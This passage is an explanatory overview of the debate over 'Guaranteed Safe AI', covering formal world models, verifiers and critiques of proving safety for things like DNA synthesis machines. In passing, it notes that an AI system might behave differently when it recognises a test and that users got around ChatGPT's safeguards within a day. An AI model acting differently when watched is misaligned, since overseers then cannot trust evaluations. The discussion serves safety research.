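### From software to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach combines a formal model of how the system affects its surroundings (a "world model"), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures that an attacker later finds, and an AI system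 might behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only its internal design, not the landing. Dickson considers most serious AI threats too complicated to model. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a harmful virus, one would have to predict what any given virus does to a human body, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered only a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with such a proof, a user would have to establish that the real machine matches the one in the proof.

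Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can include probabilities. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives a longer answer. Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 proposal, argues that a formal model doesn't have to be precise as long as everything it predicts is true. For example, it can predict that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if one might. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Monitors could watch for behaviour the model didn't predict and switch to a safer backup system. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't suited to chatbots, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical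 grids.

Ammann was replying partly to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of biological prediction was far beyond the state of the art. The reply did not settle the dispute. One commenter called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That overstates the problem, because when a proof depends on a formal model, there is good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. The commenter also called the whole approach vaporware because nobody had yet demonstrated it.

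Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answered in the same discussion that the DNA machine wouldn't have to predict anything about biology. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. "The machine never makes a sequence that isn't on the list" is a safety property, and for the machine's software it is much like the properties that people and agents have already proved. The proof wouldn't show that the listed sequences are harmless, which the board would have to judge, or that nobody has tampered with the machine.
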